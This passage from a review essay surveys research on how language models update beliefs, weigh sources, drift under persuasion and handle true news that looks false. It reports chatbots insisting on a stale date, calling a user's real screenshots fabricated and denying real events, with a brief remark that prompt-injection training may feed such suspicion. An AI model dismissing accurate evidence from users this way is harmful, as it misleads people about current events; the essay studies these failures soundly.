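The triple on turn 3 fits the only remaining rule, so the answer should stay the same. If the model gives a different set of rules, the error is a *failed stay*. The correction on turn 4 brings back the ascending rule and eliminates the range rule. If the model doesn't make this change, the error is a *failed update*. On turn 5, the expert endorses a rule that the first triple has already excluded. If the model answers incorrectly but would have answered correctly without the expert's remark, the error is a *failed isolation*.

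BeliefTrack tests the three failures in separate episodes. It also has a circuit-diagnosis task, where the candidates are faults such as a dead battery and the evidence is meter readings.

### Failure rates before and after training

Xu and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, before and after training them on one of the two tasks. Each cell shows, in order, the percentages of items with a failed stay, failed update and failed isolation.

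| Model | Rule discovery | Circuit diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original | 99 / 98 / 97 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on rules | 0 / 2 / 20 | 6 / 28 / 35 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on circuits | 42 / 74 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 20 |
| Qwen3.5, original | 47 / 60 / 84 | 43 / 63 / 95 |
| Qwen3.5, trained on rules | 6 / 8 / 19 | 20 / 21 / 35 |
| Qwen3.5, trained on circuits | 31 / 34 / 42 | 12 / 16 / 16 |

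The model goes through each item three times and fails the item if it fails any run. If failures occur at random, Qwen3.5's failed-stay rate of 47% could therefore reflect a failure rate of only about 19% per run.

Chance also inflates the isolation score. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with or without the expert's remark. In 16% of paired runs, it will be right without the remark and wrong with it. With three pairs per item, it will fail 41% of the items even though the remark had no effect. Qwen3.5's isolation rates are also based on only 43 items per task.

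Larger models do better but still make errors. In a pilot with 135 rule-discovery examples that contained irrelevant remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates of 20% to 47%.

The remarks either praised a wrong candidate, presented it as the view of an authority, or suggested it under time pressure. It is correct to ignore all of them, even the appeal to authority, because only the labeled triples count as evidence in this task. Outside the test, ignoring an authority would be less clearly correct, because the corrections show that labels can be wrong, and a confident expert's opinion would be a reason to check them again.

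Prompting the models to track valid evidence, recheck every candidate and ignore everything else had mixed results. It cut Qwen2.5's failed-stay rate on circuits from 99% to 48%, but four of Qwen3.5's six failure rates went up.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a program rewards the good ones, worked much better. The reward was the number of candidates in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number in either. For example, if only the ascending rule is possible and the model lists both the ascending and the range rule, the reward is one half. After training on rules, the average failure rate was 15% for Qwen2.5 and 18% for Qwen3.5 with this partial credit, compared with 25% and 31% when only perfect answers earned a reward.

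Training cut failure rates by an average of 70.9% across both models, both training tasks and all the tests. The average cut was about 87% on the task used in training and 55% on the other task. Failed isolations fell by about two thirds, even though the training episodes contained no irrelevant remarks. The models had learned to work from the evidence, which made them harder to distract.

The remarks in the test always pointed to a wrong candidate, so a model that ignored every remark would do as well as one that judged each one on its merits. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters too much may become less responsive to legitimate feedback.

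### Knowing the update but giving the old answer

Xu and colleagues also asked the models to rank all the candidates at each turn. After a correction, the original models often left the restored candidate near the bottom. Sometimes they ranked a correct candidate first and then omitted it from their answer, so part of the problem is in how the models turn their judgments into answers.

*When Context Changes* (2026) found a similar gap with values that change during a dialogue. When open-weight models answered with an old value, probes could still recover the current one from them. The paper attributes these errors partly to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, because several old values can together receive more attention than the current one. Redirecting attention, without further training, corrected most of the errors.

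BeliefTrack took the average difference between a trained model's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model, which cut failures by 46.1%. Some of this improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, because BeliefTrack tuned the method on the same rule-discovery examples it used for evaluation, and the original model had got all of them wrong. The result therefore can't show whether the change would spoil answers that were already right.

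### Evidence that only shifts the odds

A triple in BeliefTrack either eliminates a rule or leaves it in place, while most real evidence only makes a claim more or less probable. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven open-weight models 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and recorded the probability of heads after each flip. An observer who starts with no idea of the bias and has seen k heads in n flips should put this probability at

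$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The models' probability estimates usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far toward 0% or 100%. The smaller models could also respond quite differently when they read the same flips in a single prompt, so part of their error came from how the evidence was delivered.

Current models also differ in how far realistic evidence moves them. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models read up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis. Qwen3 moved furthest, with the odds it gave the true outcome rising by a factor of about 2.7 on average by the end. Claude Opus 5 moved least, with a factor of about 1.4. Starting from a probability of 50%, these factors would raise it to 73% and 58%. The right amount of movement depends on how strong the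 evidence was and how much each model already knew, so moving less isn't necessarily worse.

### The weight of a belief

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 2 of 4 tosses and another in 20 of 40. By the formula above, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. Each coin then lands heads in 12 of its next 16 tosses. The estimate should rise to 68% for the first coin but only 57% for the second. An observer who remembered only the 50% estimate couldn't know how far to raise it for each coin.

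The same is true of trust in a source. Suppose one news site has been right on 9 of 10 past questions and another on 90 of 100. A single new error should lower the first site's estimated accuracy from 83% to 77%, but the second's only from 89% to 88%. A reasoner can correctly resist a surprising message only if it knows how much evidence the message must outweigh. If it doesn't, it can adopt a general policy of updating a lot or a little, but either policy will be wrong for some of its beliefs.

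Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call this amount the *weight* of a belief and measure it in observations. They told nine open-weight models about earlier tosses of a coin, either as a list of outcomes or as a summary of the counts. Then they added m new tosses, usually 16, and fitted

$$p_{\text{after}}=c+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa,\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here π is the share of heads in the earlier tosses and κ is the share in the new ones. The slope a measures how much the old evidence still influences the estimate, S measures how much the new evidence influences it, and w is the weight. For an ideal observer with 64 earlier tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. The list and the summary contain the same evidence, so they should have the same weight.

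The models weighted the 64 tosses as 20 to 53 observations when the tosses were listed and as 9 to 151 when they were summarized. The weight also depended on whether the models were asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next one. The table gives the weight for the list, then for the summary, for the five largest open-weight models with complete results and for three proprietary models.

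| Model | Expected heads in 100 tosses | Next toss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 / 128 | 53 / 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 / 151 | 28 / 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 / 37 | 23 / 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 / 100 | 28 / 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 / 9 | 27 / 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 / 49 | 72 / 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 / 66 | 66 / 66 |

A weight below 64 means that the model updates too much on new tosses, and a weight above 64 that it updates too little. Qwen3.8-27B therefore updated too much after a list and too little after a summary, although the evidence was the same. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were no closer to 64 than smaller ones.

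Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the ideal. However, Li and colleagues had to question the proprietary models slightly differently, and when they questioned two open models the same way, the measured weights changed. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, so it may have counted the tosses before answering.

A simpler comparison leads to the same conclusion about the open models. The researchers took lists and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced almost equal estimates of the next toss, then added the same 16 new tosses to each. In four of the six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary, and in Qwen3-32B it moved equally far after both.

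Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate everything again from the text each time instead of keeping a running count of the evidence. To test this, they prevented Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 of 64 listed outcomes when it answered. The model had already processed the later outcomes with access to the first 48, so a stored count could have survived. But the weight of the belief fell to 29% of its original value, and the influence of the listed outcomes on the current estimate fell to 34%.

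This matters for any program that replaces a long conversation with a summary, as agent memory systems do. Keeping better track of evidence will show a benefit only where the evidence conflicts. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that Bayesian updating made no real difference on a benchmark with little contradictory evidence.

### A source that new evidence contradicts

In another version, a source told the model the coin's probability of heads, in place of the earlier tosses, and the prompt said the source's past reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. The model could then check the source against the new tosses, which was not possible in the earlier experiments with stated accuracies.

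Suppose the source is right with probability r and its figure is otherwise uninformative. If it says that the probability of heads is s, and k of m new tosses land heads, the probability that it was right becomes

$$\frac{rL}{rL+(1-r)\,\bar L},\qquad L=s^k(1-s)^{m-k}$$

where L̄ is the average of L over all possible values of s. If the 95% source says 25% and the coin then lands heads in 12 of 16 tosses, the probability that the source was right falls from 95% to 1%. If it had said 75%, the probability would have risen to 99%, and for the 55% source it would have risen to 82%. A good observer should therefore discount the weaker source from the start and abandon either source once the tosses clearly contradict it.

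Of the six models that the researchers ran themselves, only Qwen3-32B, to some extent, both discounted the less accurate source and dropped a contradicted one. Before any tosses, a 10-point change in the stated probability moved its estimate by 9.9 points when the source was 95% accurate and 8.2 points when it was 55% accurate. After 16 tosses, the more accurate source kept 83% of its original influence and the less accurate one kept 45%. For Qwen3-8B, both sources had equal influence at first, but the more accurate one then kept 77% of it and the less accurate one 30%. Llama-3.1-8B neither discounted the less accurate source nor dropped a contradicted one.

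Qwen3-32B's responses were in the right direction but the wrong size. Under the formula, the estimate should initially move by 9.5 points for the 95% source and 5.5 points for the 55% source. For stated probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, only about 7% or 8% of either source's influence should remain after the tosses. Qwen3.8-27B kept about 30% of each source's influence, so it was closer to the right amount than Qwen3-32B, even though it barely distinguished between the sources after the tosses.

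The proprietary models did better, giving the source's statement only as much weight as 0.7 to 2.1 tosses. Under the formula, it should count for at most two or three tosses in this test, because 16 tosses quickly expose a wrong figure. These results combine the two sources, so they don't show whether the models treated the two differently.

### Writing the counts down

When Li and colleagues let three of the open models reason before answering, the models gave the evidence almost exactly the right weight. They wrote down the earlier counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 observations, whether the model had read a list or a summary.

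The models' answers followed their written counts even when these were wrong. Qwen3.8-27B made 183 counting errors that should have affected its answer, and its answer matched the mistaken count in 179 of them. The models' answers matched the true counts in 64% to 79% of cases after a list, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. The models also wrote more than twice as much text when working through lists.

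Reasoning helped less when the evidence was a source's statement, because a statement gave the models nothing to count. After the new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B ignored the source in 54% of its answers. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, and Qwen3.5-122B often combined the source's figure with the observed proportion, weighting them by the source's stated accuracy. Written reasoning can therefore help a model keep track of how much evidence it has, but the model still has to decide how much to trust a source.

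New evidence may quickly override a belief installed directly in a model's activations. In two 8-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues added a direction that made the model answer as if it had seen many heads or many tails. The change persisted through a neutral passage about a library, but after 16 new tosses at most 12% of it remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for a belief based on real tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, the installed belief lasted at least as well as one based on real tosses. BeliefTrack's adjustment of activations would need a similar test, because an improved answer on one turn may not last to the next.

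### Drift in long conversations

People also discuss moral and political questions with models at length, and these have less clear-cut answers than questions about coins and number rules. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position before and after a long task. In some tasks, another model debated with them or tried to persuade them for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or whether to answer unsafe requests. In others, the models read long political texts or researched a political topic online.

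The researchers also measured the models' actions. A model might say whether it supports a policy and later choose among tools or actions that imply support or opposition. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
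| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 / 18 | 24 / 19 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13 / 26 | 10 / 24 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |

In debates, GPT-5 changed its stated positions more often than its actions, while Claude changed its actions more often. In longer persuasion attempts, stated positions changed early, but actions kept changing in later rounds. An evaluation that only asks for a model's opinion could therefore miss much of the change. Even if stated positions and actions changed at the same rate, they might not agree, because the changes could be on different questions.

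Taking part in a conversation can also change how a model weighs evidence. Samanta and colleagues had models judge who was at fault in disputes described on Reddit. Models that talked with the person who posted the dispute favored that person more than models that only read the same evidence did.

Geng and colleagues describe the drift as a risk to reliability, but their data can't show how much of it was unwarranted, because moral and political questions have no agreed answers and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. The shifts were too large to be mere wavering around the midpoint. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side during debates.

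The reading experiment provides better evidence that something other than argument changed models' positions. The researchers removed the sentences most closely related to each political question, up to 200 per question, and Grok 4 still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases with conservative texts. They conclude that the broader framing of a text changes a model's views more than specific information does. However, they selected the sentences by similarity of meaning, so they may have missed relevant arguments expressed in different words.

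Longer excerpts from conservative texts generally caused larger shifts, up to the longest excerpts of 80,000 tokens. A longer excerpt can contain more arguments, but they all come from one author with one point of view. A model that treats each page as independent evidence will give that author too much weight.

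## How deployed chatbots treat true news that looks false

Deployed chatbots have to update their beliefs to cover the time since their training ended, which is much longer than a conversation. A model's *training cutoff* is the last date its training text covers. Its stored knowledge includes neither later events nor the rumors and hoaxes people have made up since, so a true report and a fabricated one can look equally unfamiliar to it.

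### What a gap in knowledge is worth

The absence of an event from the training text is good evidence against it only if the text would have mentioned it. Suppose the text mentions 95% of major events from before the cutoff. If a user describes such an event and the model has no knowledge of it, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/1, or 1/20, and a belief of 50% should fall to about 5%. If the event is supposed to have happened after the cutoff, the text would not mention it whether or not it happened, so the ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 50%. A model that lowers its belief in both cases will mistake real news for fabrication.

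To tell true but surprising news from false claims, a model needs to know roughly when its training text ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the cutoff dates developers publish are unreliable and that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past them. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looked for cutoffs by asking models about events nobody could have predicted and finding where their scores dropped. Most models had one or two such points, but Mixtral-8x22B had three. Beyond the drop, Gemma 3-4B declined to answer 13% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. Declining is sensible when a model doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model would accept the answer if someone supplied it.

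The model also needs to know the current date. Even without a clock, it could infer that the date is after its training cutoff, because a developer can't release a model before its training text ends. Members of the public often talk to a model a year or more after its cutoff.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release, and described the exchange on the social network X. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the model insisted that it was still 2024, the last year in its training data. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, Gemini replied that they were fabricated and pointed out supposed signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy then realized that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once it was on,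 Gemini checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologized for doubting him.

An ideal reasoner would have updated sooner, even if it initially favored 2024 and gave 2025 only a 1% chance. If one user in ten would show a model the day's real news, but only one in a thousand would forge news from the future, the articles would be 100 times as likely to appear if the year were 2025, which should raise that 1% to about 50%. Gemini instead treated the evidence as further proof of a trick. Since the material was real, Gemini must have either invented the signs of manipulation or misread harmless details. This is another example of the entrenchment problem, in which a reasoner distrusts the evidence that could correct it.

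Gemini rejected evidence from the user but accepted similar evidence from its own search tool. It may have been responding to the source, since a user can fake a screenshot more easily than a live search result. If so, Gemini differs from most of the models that Shapira and colleagues tested, which gave a tool's answer nearly as much weight when the user reported it as when it came directly from the tool. But the search tool also let Gemini choose its own queries and retrieve any number of reports, so it's unclear whether the source or the amount of evidence made the difference.

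Search didn't always remove the doubt. *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a forum post from February 2026, describes Gemini 3.0 Pro answering questions about current events with search switched on. Asked who led the Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but according to the visible summary of its reasoning, the search results, which were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, suggested "alternate reality or satire". For another question, the summary described the results as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that the model was being tested. According to the post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually, though it spent a lot of time treating the present as hypothetical.

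One reader of the post wondered whether this suspicion was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. An attacker may also describe a strange situation to change how the model acts, so training against such attacks could plausibly make it doubt strange news too, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### The capture of Maduro

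President Trump announced Maduro's capture on social media hours after the strike of 3 January, as Fortune (2026) reported. When WIRED asked about it that day, ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search service built on language models, both denied it. Perplexity answered that no such invasion had taken place and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". It added that any sensational claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR calls this answer technically accurate because of the date it gives, but that seems too generous, since Perplexity also said there had been no invasion. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake, according to Marcus.

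WIRED said the denials were to be expected from models whose training had ended before the raid. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which wrote the CJR article, disagreed. On 5 January its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so an old cutoff can't be the whole explanation. The Tow Center concluded that the main problem was inconsistent decisions about when to search.

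A search costs money and makes the user wait, so companies don't run one for every question. An automated router decides from the wording and context whether to search, and the companies don't disclose how it works. The router can therefore skip the search and leave the chatbot to answer from stored knowledge, even when only today's news has the answer. Perplexity's spokesperson gave WIRED a different reason, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system used less computation on the question and may have fallen back on old data. If an improbable premise helped trigger the flag, the system would do less checking on improbable claims, which need it most.

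The repeat test is good evidence that the cutoff was not the sole cause, but weaker evidence that the router behaves erratically. Marcus also got correct answers from ChatGPT a couple of hours after he read of the failure, and he suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. Far more coverage had also appeared by 5 January, and a router might respond to how much people are writing about a topic. Republic World (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok around that time and found most of the answers accurate. Separating random routing from a patch or growing coverage would have required asking the same question many times within the same hour.

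The chatbots that dismissed users' screenshots as fakes had some reason for suspicion, because forged pictures of the capture were circulating widely. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced some of them to Google's AI tools and noted that officials had not yet released any images of Maduro in custody. A model could correctly identify such a picture as fake and still be wrong to deny the event. People forge pictures of real events as well as imaginary ones, so a fake picture is weak evidence about whether the event took place.

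Reports like these show that the error occurs. They can't show how often, because people publicize a chatbot's striking failures and not the many times it got the news right. They also can't show which current models make the error, because the Gemini and ChatGPT versions involved date from 2025 or earlier, and companies can change how they route searches without notice.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

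For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions from 9 to 22 February 2026, based on each day's BBC reports in six languages. Every chatbot could search the web, and the prompts stated the date. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Without search, accuracy on the American and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%.

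The chatbots seldom erred because they disbelieved what they had found. In 71.5% of the 1,497 errors, they had found nothing useful or had found a different article with different details. Suzgun and colleagues labeled 123 errors, about 1% of all 12,600 answers, "inference override", meaning that the model had retrieved evidence but replaced it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of these, at 21.2% of its errors, but it made so few errors that they were only about 1.3% of its answers.

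Those figures are rough, because three language models classified the errors and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. Some of the apparent overrides may also have been reasonable. For example, one BBC article said the India-Bangladesh border was 2,500 miles long, and a model that chose the usual official figure of 4,096 km was marked wrong.

The study also doesn't directly test whether chatbots deny that true events happened. The ordinary questions had five options, and none let a model answer that the event hadn't happened. In a separate one-day test without options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. And most of the day's news isn't hard to believe. For example, a question about which city would host the next round of peace talks tests whether a chatbot can find a detail, but the answer is unlikely to contradict anything the model learned in training.

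Suzgun and colleagues tested the opposite error by changing a detail in the question so that its premise was false. The table compares each model's accuracy on the ordinary questions with how often it noticed the false premise and how often it chose the correct option on 100 altered ones.

| Model | Ordinary questions correct | False premise noticed | Altered questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
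| Grok 4 | 95% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 36% | 19% |

In at least 32 cases, Claude detected a false premise but still chose a wrong option. This resembles the behavior of the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment that questioned an analyst's statistics but endorsed the analyst anyway. Grok chose the correct option at least 11 times without detecting the false premise. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to Grok's strong retrieval, which often found the right information regardless of how the question was worded.

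Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. One altered question asked what percentage of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53% but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A model failed if it chose 53% rather than a sixth option, that it had insufficient information. Overlooking the wrong attribution is a real mistake, but a much smaller one than believing in an event that never took place. The altered questions also covered only four days of news in English.

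### False claims accepted as news

Chatbots used to avoid many of these questions. *Leading AI Chatbots Stumped When Asked About Biden’s Decision to Drop Out* (Landymore, July 2024) describes chatbots that were confused about that month's political news or unwilling to discuss it. As they gained access to the web, they began to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarizes an audit by NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share on which they repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

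The chatbots gave more false answers in 2025 partly because they answered more prompts, but their answers also became less reliable. In 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts and repeated a false claim in response to 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. By 2025, 35% of their answers were false. However, the prompts concerned different news each year and may have become harder.

A single web page can mislead a chatbot that searches the web. In February 2026 a technology journalist published a blog post that falsely named him the world's best hot-dog-eating tech reporter. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. Nothing in the models' stored knowledge contradicted him, and no other source covered the subject. But an ideal reasoner would have given the claim almost no weight,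 because its author benefited from it and could have written the same thing whether or not it was true.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, described a longer trial in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims the reporters were checking, usually just before publishing their own findings. They asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several models labeled a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Grok was also wrong about footage of a blaze close to Glasgow's main railway station, which it took to show Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

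In most of the errors, a chatbot accepted something false, but in at least four it denied something true. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its article. Grok denied that the party Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. Grok also corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani once Full Fact's article was available, but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. It may have relied on information from before its training cutoff, although the trial can't confirm this.

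Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't yield an error rate. The balance between the two kinds of error also means little, because fact-checkers pick claims they suspect are false, so the chatbots had few chances to deny something true. Google objected that the trial used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel and pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. Full Fact replied in part that outsiders can't tell which version a company's app is using.

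More recent chatbots did fairly well against state propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. In mid-July they asked these questions of the six chatbots most used in the United States, all with web access. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

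The sources available online seem to have affected the results. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, who found that chatbots answer less accurately when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. However, a chatbot can fail to debunk a falsehood without accepting it. The NewsGuard audit *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

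One of NPR's questions was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled the monastery, and every chatbot rejected the premise. Gemini attributed the story to a Russian disinformation campaign. WIRED's question in January also asked for the reason behind a startling event, the invasion of Venezuela. ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected that premise too and blamed misinformation, but the invasion had happened. A chatbot that rejected every startling premise would score perfectly on NPR's questions, so a high score on them doesn't show that a chatbot would accept true news that looks false.

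A few researchers have begun mixing true and false claims about events after a model's cutoff. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) began with 20 events and dropped 12 because GPT-4o mini already had information about them. Its final set has 40 true claims and 240 false ones generated by AI. The model classified 122 of the false claims as ones it could judge from general knowledge, such as the fact that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips in people, and 108 as ones it had no reliable basis to judge. General knowledge can therefore expose many fabrications about events the model has no information about, but it leaves many others undecided. These counts rely on the model's own assessment of what it could judge.

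### Using how changeable a fact is

A model without search results can also consider whether the fact in question is of a kind that changes. Suppose an official stays in office for four years on average and the chance of a change is the same every month. Fifteen months after a model's cutoff, there is about a 27% chance that someone else holds the office. If a source with 95% accuracy reports a change, that report has a likelihood ratio of 19 and should raise the probability to 87%. If the model starts with a 2% belief that it has a historical date wrong, a correction from the same source should raise that to only 28%. An ideal reasoner would therefore usually accept the new official and keep the old date, even though it trusted the source equally in both cases.

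Models have some of the information they need to tell which surprising claims to accept. *MuLan* (2024) trained probes on models' internal representations and found that these representations encoded whether a fact can change over time. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) asked whether models use this information when a document contradicts them. They built a benchmark, WikiRecentChanges, from the Wikidata database, using both facts that had recently changed and facts that had not.

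The models often mentioned, unprompted, that a fact might have changed when it had, and almost never when it hadn't. But this seldom affected their final answers. Telling the models to consider how changeable each fact was made them mention change more often but didn't make them more accurate. Smaller models rarely detected that the document contradicted what they had learned. Larger models detected the conflict and judged that the fact could have changed, but didn't answer accordingly.

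The forum post described the reverse in Gemini 3.0 Pro, whose reasoning dismissed the news as fiction while its answers accepted it. Neither a model's suspicion of a report nor its recognition that the world may have changed reliably predicts its answer.

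## Training, memory designs and written rules for weighing sources

Ordinary training on text may already teach a model which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this with two artificial sources. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, on definitions of the aliases and on questions about them with answers, such as what xyz did (queen). In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source and "xyz" is the alias. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only from this training.

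In the second stage, the model trained on true definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Since the second stage contained no answers to check the definitions against, this difference must come from what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. It was larger when the tag had been a more consistent guide to the truth, and it also grew with model size, first becoming noticeable at one billion parameters.

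This kind of trust affects what a model stores in its weights. A model could learn more from an encyclopedia than from an anonymous forum during training and still believe whatever a user pastes into a prompt. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the effect also disappeared if the definitions put the name before the alias. On the same test, definitions with a third tag, which the model hadn't seen before, worked better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, and the reliable tag worked better than the new one when they merged the two stages. Taken at face value, though, the result suggests that the first stage taught the model to discount both sources, and the unreliable one more. The model would then be better at telling the sources apart but less willing to learn from either.

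### Learning from an ideal reasoner

Training usually rewards a model for the right answer, which isn't always the answer the evidence supports. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares these two targets on a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the assistant has to work out how much the user cares about each.

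An ideal assistant starts with a probability for every possible set of preferences θ. After the user picks flight c from the options O in round i, it updates by

$$P(\theta\mid D_i)\propto P(c_i\mid O_i,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid D_{i-1})$$

where D is everything seen so far, and it recommends the flight that looks best on average under these probabilities. One copy of Gemma-2 9B had trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations and another on the user's actual choices. On new conversations, the first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model was close to chance, which is a third.

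The comparison favors the first copy, because the score measures agreement with the assistant that copy learned to imitate. But there is good reason to expect imitation to help. The ideal assistant bases its recommendations only on the evidence so far, whereas a model trained on the user's actual choices gets credit for lucky guesses in the first round, when nobody can know what the user cares about.

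Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user's preferences, and put those beliefs into the ideal assistant's decision formula. The first copy's beliefs gave 86% agreement, barely above the 84% for its own choices, so it was already choosing about as well as its beliefs allowed. The second copy's beliefs gave 78%, against 69% for its own choices, so it had information about the user that it wasn't using.

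A model can therefore handle its beliefs well and still be wrong. Likewise, a reasoner whose prior is far too low can apply Bayes's theorem perfectly and still reject a claim it should accept. Training it to update correctly won't correct the prior. The flight task didn't test poor priors or include sources of differing reliability. The closest it came was making some of the user's choices random. One random choice made no clear difference to either copy, and three lowered both copies' agreement with the ideal.

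Better beliefs do not necessarily lead to better actions either. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split the loss from a bad decision into the loss from having the wrong belief and the loss from not acting on one's belief. If an editor loses 9 points for printing a false correction and 1 point for leaving out a true one, printing is worthwhile only when the correction is more than 90% likely to be true. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, but the model gives a probability of 80% and still recommends printing. The recommendation is right, but only because it doesn't follow from the model's stated belief. Acting on that belief would have added 0.5 points to the average loss.

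Sun and colleagues found that rewarding models only for accurate beliefs improved their beliefs but not necessarily their decisions, while rewarding only good decisions improved decisions without improving beliefs. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on the test questions having the same format as the training questions. So a model trained to give the right final answer about a doubtful report may not have learned anything about how doubtful the report is.

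### Judging peers by their record

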